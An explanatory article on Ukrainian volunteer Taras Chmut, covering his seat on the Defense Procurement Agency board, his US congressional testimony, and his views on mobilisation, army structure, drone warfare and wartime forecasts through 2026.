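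Fedorov's reason was Chmut's experience of buying for the front at Come Back Alive. *Volunteer Chmut joins Supervisory Board of Defense Procurement Agency* lists what Fedorov wanted from the agency and its board: find out what the front needed, buy what worked there, shorten the wait between payment and delivery, react faster to new technology, and lower prices through competition. He gave no figures or deadlines, so it is hard to judge how far the board has succeeded.

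The board's clearest result so far came in August 2026, when it hired the accounting firm Baker Tilly to audit the agency's 2025 finances, according to an agency notice reported by the regional news site Пульс Запоріжжя. The agency's director, Arsen Zhumadilov, who had replaced Bezrukova, put its overdue debts at 18.02 billion hryvnias at the end of 2025. The Anti-Corruption Action Centre put them at 45.8 billion, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The CPC accuses Zhumadilov of concealing expired contracts*.

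Zhumadilov also told Babel that overdue debts came to 3.1 per cent, nearly all from contracts signed before 2025. If that percentage refers to his 18 billion, the centre's figure would be nearly 8 per cent, more than the 5 per cent reported for Bezrukova's year. A financial audit should help settle the size of the debts but won't establish whether the agency bought the right weapons. The board as a whole decided to hire the auditors, and Chmut's part in that decision is not public.

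Chmut has also estimated that Ukrainian factories can make three times as many weapons as the state's procurement money can buy, according to *TOP news Chmut Taras*, a page of headlines on the news site Censor.NET. He concluded that Ukraine should allow exports and earn money abroad. Zhumadilov similarly said in LB.ua's *Arsen Zhumadilov* (2025) that Ukraine could pay for only half of the drones its manufacturers could produce.

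The two estimates cover different goods, so they don't contradict each other, and a good deal of capacity is probably idle. The "three times" figure is harder to rely on. Bezrukova's shell factory had official approval for an order it couldn't fill because it lacked workers and gunpowder. Money from exports would help with idle production lines, but foreign orders for anything affected by the gunpowder shortage would compete with the army's own orders.

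### The summer and autumn of 2026

Fedorov lost his post in July 2026. The public explanation was a long conflict between the ministry and the General Staff. Oleksandr Syrskyi, by then commander-in-chief, said he was surprised by news of a conflict and apologised to Fedorov.

Chmut gave a different explanation in an interview published on 20 July, which 24 Канал's *Не через конфлікт із Сирським* (2026) summarised the next day. He thought the main cause was Fedorov's attempt to change how the state bought weapons, which stopped deals that politicians and arms companies had already made: "Everyone had agreed on something with everyone, and Mykhailo stopped this process". Chmut ranked tension with the armed forces and the General Staff second, and Fedorov's growing political weight and popularity third. He thought the three together could have been enough.

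Chmut was guessing at motives, and owed the board seat to Fedorov, but the first cause has some support. In August a defence-industry source told RBC-Ukraine that the ministry had tried to replace direct purchases with tenders based on technical specifications, and that the new system had never started while the old one no longer worked. The ministry accused the agency of doing nothing, and the agency said it was waiting for the ministry's specifications. If this account is right, the reform did threaten existing arrangements, but manufacturers could also have resented it simply because orders had stopped. The breakdown can't have been complete before July, because drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias were signed in the first half of the year.

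The Anti-Corruption Action Centre went much further than Chmut and said the main purpose of the dismissal was to steal from the defence budget. The centre's later complaints about the board can't prove that intent.

Zhumadilov announced his resignation on 20 August and left on the 31st, although his contract ran until March 2027. He gave personal reasons and denied outside influence, but RBC-Ukraine's source had blamed the procurement deadlock. He had named Oleh Klots, a former head of the state's medical procurement agency, as acting director, but on 1 September 24 Канал reported that Artem Romaniukov had been given the job with the supervisory board's support. Romaniukov had worked on electronic procurement at the ministry, which told him to continue the move to tenders. Fedorov's reform therefore continued, at least officially, after he was no longer minister.

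A new dispute followed over two independent seats on the board. In September the Anti-Corruption Action Centre objected to the recruitment firm the ministry had chosen, because the firm's owner had worked in the President's Office under Andriy Yermak. According to the Centre for Investigative Journalism, it also said that applicants had only ten days to submit their documents, too little time for some foreigners to obtain a certificate of no criminal record. Applications closed on 23 October, more than three weeks after that complaint, so the ministry may have extended the deadline. In November the ministry refused to tell the centre who had applied, saying its procedure didn't provide for releasing the names.

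The contest doesn't affect Chmut's seat, which the ministry fills. 24 Канал still described him as a board member on 21 July, after Fedorov's dismissal, and no recall appears to have followed, so he is probably still on the board in December 2026. But the minister who wanted him there has gone, and in January 2025 a minister recalled both state representatives one day after an unwelcome vote.

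## Chmut as a public commentator on the war

The July 2026 interview about Fedorov's dismissal was one of many that Chmut has given. He has been the main host of the podcast *Frontline Chat* since January 2022, the month before the full-scale invasion, and often gives long interviews to Ukrainian journalists, which other outlets then quote in their headlines. Foreign newspapers have quoted him more briefly, including the Wall Street Journal on Western armour in September 2023 and the Financial Times on drones in February 2026. According to Chmut, whose account Ukranews repeats, he had planned in early 2022 to leave the foundation.

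Forbes Ukraine put Chmut on its "30 under 30" list in 2022, and the Ukrainian Catholic University gave him its Light of Justice award in 2023. In 2026 the magazine Focus ranked him first among volunteers on its list of the 100 most influential Ukrainians. This attention led to talk of a political career, but in RBC-Ukraine's *There's no understanding in society that the front is priority zero* (2023) he said he had no interest in one and had received no offers. RBC-Ukraine also called him extremely cautious about forecasting the war, a description that was fair in 2023 but less so later.

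### The Helsinki Commission, December 2022

On 7 December 2022, Chmut testified in Washington before the US Helsinki Commission, which monitors security and human rights in Europe and is made up mainly of members of Congress. Before the hearing, the commission said it wanted to find out why units with advanced Western weapons still lacked combat optics, secure radios and vehicles for evacuating casualties.

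According to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's official transcript, *Crowdsourcing Victory* (2023), Chmut's one request was that the United States take Ukraine out of the "crime control" columns of its export licensing chart, so that holographic weapon sights, among other things, could arrive faster. The U.S. Commerce Department gives one or more reasons for controlling each class of sensitive goods, and the chart shows which reasons apply to each country. An exporter needs a licence if a reason for controlling the goods is marked for the destination country. When Representative Ruben Gallego asked what difference the change would make, Chmut said deliveries would speed up "tremendously" but didn't say how long a licence took or how many sights were waiting.

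The US does not seem to have made the change, though the evidence is indirect. Militarnyi's *Taras Chmut called on the USA to exclude Ukraine from the Crime* presented the request as an appeal to Congress, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the chart. After amendments in November 2024, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart* still had eight marks in Ukraine's row, compared with five for Poland and two for Britain. The rules reproduced by CustomsMobile in February 2026 still applied crime-control licensing to class 0A504, which includes holographic sights. *Classification Details* also lists regional stability as a reason for controlling that class, so removing Ukraine from the crime-control columns might still have left some sights subject to licensing.

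Representative Joe Wilson asked how the foundation made sure nobody diverted its equipment. Chmut answered that its field managers could visit any unit at any time, inspect the equipment and confirm that a missing item had been lost in battle. Such visits are a better check than a unit's own records, but Chmut didn't say how often the managers made them or what they found.

Chmut testified to the commission that the foundation had raised over $250 million since 2014. That figure looks wrong, because the foundation's published income up to late December 2022 comes to about $200 million, even at the stronger exchange rate of early that year. He may have been including goods donated by American partners.

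### Mobilisation from the age of 20

In April 2024 President Zelenskyy lowered the mobilisation age from 27 to 25 by signing a law he had left unsigned since the previous June. Days later Chmut told the journalist Roman Kravets that the age should be 20. In Ukrainian News Agency's *Mobilization into army should be from age of 20*, Chmut accepts 25 as a step but says it came too late. The army was looking for spare soldiers in its rear units, but Chmut didn't expect it to find enough to bring fighting units up to even 80 per cent strength. Below that strength, it could not rotate frontline soldiers normally, let alone send anyone home.

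The hardest objection to answer is demographic. Births in Ukraine fell through the 1990s to a low in 2001, so men in their early twenties in 2024 came from unusually small generations, and the country will need them after the war as workers and parents. Chmut answered in the interview that survival came first. He said that if Ukraine went on wasting time, those already killed and maimed would have suffered in vain, and that putting off unpopular decisions would only bring bigger problems.

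That answer works only if the extra recruits would reach the front, and Chmut's own later figures make this doubtful. In November 2025 he said that Ukraine mobilised about 30,000 people a month on paper but only about 20,000 reached military units. Some of the rest had documents proving they were exempt, some were unfit, and some walked out. Others stayed in training centres because the procedure for discharging them worked badly, which could cost the state tens of billions of hryvnias a year. Not all of those 10,000 could have become soldiers, but an army that loses a third of its intake would probably lose many 20-year-olds too. There is therefore a good case for repairing the system before lowering the age.

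Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, has rejected this approach. In Euromaidan Press' *Frontline in Ukraine reduced to "robotic kill zone," Zaluzhnyi says* (2026), he says that traditional mobilisation has "completely exhausted itself" on both sides and that future mobilisation will be technological and economic. Chmut had partly answered this in 2023, when people had similar hopes for Western aircraft, by saying that aircraft "don't capture trenches" and that land is not liberated until infantry hold it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Chmut also wants to spare some people from the infantry. According to Odessa Journal's *Taras Chmut* (2024), he argued in the April interview that top programmers should make products for the armed forces instead of serving as machine-gunners.

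Public consent is a problem for either approach. OSW cites a March 2025 survey in which 58 per cent of respondents expressed understanding for people who avoid service. By July 2026 Chmut was attributing the problem to soldiers' experience. He said that everyone knows someone in the army, and that person becomes either the best advert for serving or the opposite. The foundation's analysts had reached much the same view in their study of why contract soldiers were leaving.

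### Permanent corps and cheaper weapons

In 2023 Chmut backed larger permanent formations for the army, at first divisions. In 2024 he argued for corps, which group several brigades under one permanent headquarters. Ukraine was then running much of the front through temporary groupings, which took on brigades for a sector and later gave them up. A permanent commander knows the brigades and must keep working with them in whatever condition a battle leaves them, whereas a temporary one can wear them out and move on.

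Ukraine started forming corps, but by November 2025 Chmut was explaining why the reform had stalled. Tsuba and Gusiev collected his explanation from three interviews for Babel, in *The head of the "Come Back Alive" foundation Taras Chmut says that*. Chmut described a brigade with two battalions in the Sumy region, two in the Kharkiv region, its artillery near Pokrovsk and another battalion recovering near Kyiv, while the brigade itself held a sector in Zaporizhzhia. If the army pulled such units out to reunite them, the front would give way where they had been. Each corps also needed its own engineers, medics and artillery, so the army was creating new units when it couldn't fill the old ones. Corps may still be the right structure, but the reform worsened the shortage of people, which was Chmut's greatest worry.

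Chmut told the Wall Street Journal in September 2023 that much of the Western armour sent to Ukraine was underperforming because its designers had expected low- or medium-intensity conflicts. He wanted simpler, cheaper systems in larger numbers. The foundation's purchases moved in that direction, from three Bayraktars in 2022 to about 16,500 FPV drones in one set of orders in 2026. Complex Western vehicles remained useful, though, and the Kyiv Independent's *Counterattacking through the kill zone, Ukrainian troops brace for new Russian offensives* (2026) includes a picture of an American Bradley in use near the Zaporizhzhia front that March.

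### The kill zone, ground robots and AI

Small drones have done more than anything else to make all vehicles vulnerable. In February 2026 Chmut told the Financial Times that warfare had changed in a "radical way" and that the "kill zone" was growing every month, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Technology proving ground*. The remark is sometimes dated to 2025. Soldiers were using the term "kill zone" long before this war, although DroneXL (2026) credits Chmut with naming the concept.

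The kill zone here is the strip on either side of the front line in which drones find and hit almost anything that moves. The Financial Times put its depth at about 15 kilometres. A few months later, *The Kill Zone* (Lee and Putiata, 2026) gave 15, 20 or more, up from a couple of kilometres earlier in the war, and DW's *Ukraine's kill zone, where drones hunt humans* (2026) gave up to 30. These estimates don't all use the same definition, so they can't confirm growth "every month", but it is clear enough that the zone has deepened.

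DroneXL repeats a case from the Financial Times that also complicates the argument about mobilisation. Two infantrymen near Orikhiv held a position for 165 days while the army tried 30 times to relieve them, until they could leave under cover of thick fog. A shortage of recruits makes rotation harder, but in this case drones were blocking the way, and younger replacements would have faced them too.

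Ground robots are one possible way round this. In June 2026 Chmut told LIGA.net that they could soon change warfare considerably, and compared their arrival with that of tanks in the First World War. Ukraine planned to build 50,000 of them in 2026, according to Charter 97's *Ukraine Is Deploying Combat Robots On A Mass Scale Against Russian Troops* (2026), which retells a Business Insider report. Many don't survive even a few missions, but the military accepts these losses because the robots save soldiers. LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) describes robots evacuating a 77-year-old woman and helping to destroy a Russian stronghold in Kupiansk, but it also says the sector is developing more slowly than aerial drones and that deliveries for 2026 were in doubt. Chmut's comparison may fit these problems too, since the tanks of 1916 were few and unreliable, and armies took years to learn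 how to use them.

Chmut has said little about AI in weapons. In the April 2024 interview, he said AI was changing how some systems were used but could not change the course of the war, at least in the short term. He said many teams were working on optical navigation and automatic tracking, recognition and target designation. FPV drones could be automated to reduce the human role, though every stage raised problems. Chmut does not appear to have taken a public position on whether a weapon should choose its own targets.

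### Which side breaks first

In August 2023, during Ukraine's counteroffensive, Chmut saw a general trend towards victory but warned that it might not last. By April 2024, after the counteroffensive had failed to break through, he was gloomier. When Kravets asked him to describe the war as a football score, he had Russia leading 3–2 after 45 minutes. He had earlier put the score at 2–2 after 30. Sharing the interview online, he wrote, "We won't win this war. But we haven't lost it yet."

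Chmut made a more hopeful comment in May 2025, while Ukraine, Russia and the United States were discussing a ceasefire. Ukranews lists it among his "scandals" and says he called an end to the war disadvantageous for Ukraine and a Russian defeat imminent. Its quotation from the television news service TSN is milder: "It seems to me that they are closer to crumbling and losing." Chmut continued, "That is why they are ready for it", and said Ukraine was ready to go on fighting. The meaning of "it" is unclear in the quotation, but it most likely refers to a halt to the war.

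On that reading, Chmut was arguing against settling while the other side seemed weaker, and a critic could reasonably say he opposed ending the war then. But he doesn't say in the quotation that peace is disadvantageous or that defeat is imminent, and he doesn't seem to oppose a settlement on principle. In November 2025 he said that if Ukraine's aim was simply to keep its statehood, it had already succeeded, and the logical course would be to freeze the war and negotiate.

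A better criticism is that Chmut also said more than once in May 2025 that Ukraine "still" had the people and the means. A year before those remarks, he had called people the army's first priority and said there were not enough of them. Six months after them, he said the shortage was leading the front to collapse.

By 2026 Russia was under more strain but had not broken. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) expected the risk of economic and social instability there to rise during the year, but considered a complete economic collapse very unlikely (*Venemaa majanduse ees seisavad ainult halvad valikud*, 2026). Kuzio (2026) went further in *A Perfect Storm*, arguing that Russia was losing the war, with casualties reportedly exceeding volunteer recruitment. Chmut's forecast is hard to prove wrong, and therefore less useful, because he had said only that Russia was "closer" and had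 set no date.

Chmut's warning of November 2025 was much more specific. He said that sectors held by battalions were already failing, that whole brigades would follow, and that the process would end in collapse. In the worst case, Ukraine would lose its statehood. On the current course, the front would end up along the Dnipro, the river that divides the country roughly in half. According to the reasoning given by Tsuba and Gusiev, units were losing about as many people each month as they received, more soldiers were leaving without permission, and mobilisation was falling. A company might have 11 people left, and a brigade about 200 at the front.

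Eight months later Chmut told Kravets that Russia's offensive had slowed and that Ukraine was conducting a successful strategic defence. *We Won't Win the War Without Institutional Transformation*, Come Back Alive's own summary of the interview, reports him as saying that in February and May 2026 Ukraine regained more land than it lost, for the first time.

The February claim is plausible. Ukraine's military reported recovering 400 square kilometres that month, according to The Independent's *Ukraine front line mapped*, after estimated Russian gains of 389 in January. But the 400 is Ukraine's own count of land recovered, and Chmut was talking about the net change. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst with Finland's Black Bird Group, told The Independent that it would be hard for either side to break the deadlock where it mattered. Most of the Ukrainian gains were in the south-east, away from the more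 important fighting in the east.

Chmut credited FPV drones, medium-range and deep strikes, and ground robots with keeping Ukraine in the fight, and said European money paid for much of this. More soldiers can hardly explain why the front held. In April 2026 the head of the foundation's analytical department said that a brigade of 3,000 might have under 150 people on the front, fewer than the 200 Chmut had given in November, and in July Chmut still called people the biggest problem. His explanation fits DW's report that the kill zone had made large offensives nearly impossible. A thin line of infantry is much less dangerous to the defender if the attacker can't bring up enough troops to exploit the gaps. Russia's difficulty in replacing casualties probably helped too.

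In November, Chmut described the shortage of people correctly but overestimated its consequences. His warning was partly conditional, since he spoke of a "current scenario" and complained that Ukraine had no strategy for changing it. But he also said there was no prospect of the situation changing, and it changed within months. He was more accurate about the commander-in-chief. He said in November that replacing Syrskyi would change nothing because the fault lay in the system, and the improvement of February and May came before Zelenskyy dismissed Syrskyi in July.

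The forecasts of May and November look less contradictory alongside an interview that Chmut gave to Suspilne in late November 2025. According to its headline, Chmut said that Russia and Ukraine were both approaching collapse, and that the question was which would get there first. Chmut repeated the idea in July 2026, saying Ukraine's task was to make sure Russia reached that point first. Chmut has apparently thought for some time that the war depends on which of two exhausted countries collapses first, and has changed predictions about which it will be as the news changed. This view is reasonable, but the May and November interviews each gave only half of it.

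Chmut's latest major warning was about the winter of 2026–27. In ZN.ua's *«Думайте про село або закордон вже зараз»* (2026), published on 20 July, he said that the last winter had been the worst yet for millions of Ukrainians and that the next could be even worse. He said that Ukraine could not reliably stop Russian ballistic missiles and that Russia was stockpiling jet-powered drones that existing interceptors could not catch. Rebuilding the energy system would take more than a year, and the upheaval at the Ministry of Defence was distracting the government from preparing. He advised people to start thinking in July about where they would spend the winter, and said some might need to move to a village, a small town or abroad.

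This time Chmut said openly that a political agreement with Russia could change the outlook. ZN.ua reported that mayors were also concerned about preparations and complained that they lacked resources. As of early December 2026, the coldest months are still to come, so it is too soon to say whether the forecast was right.
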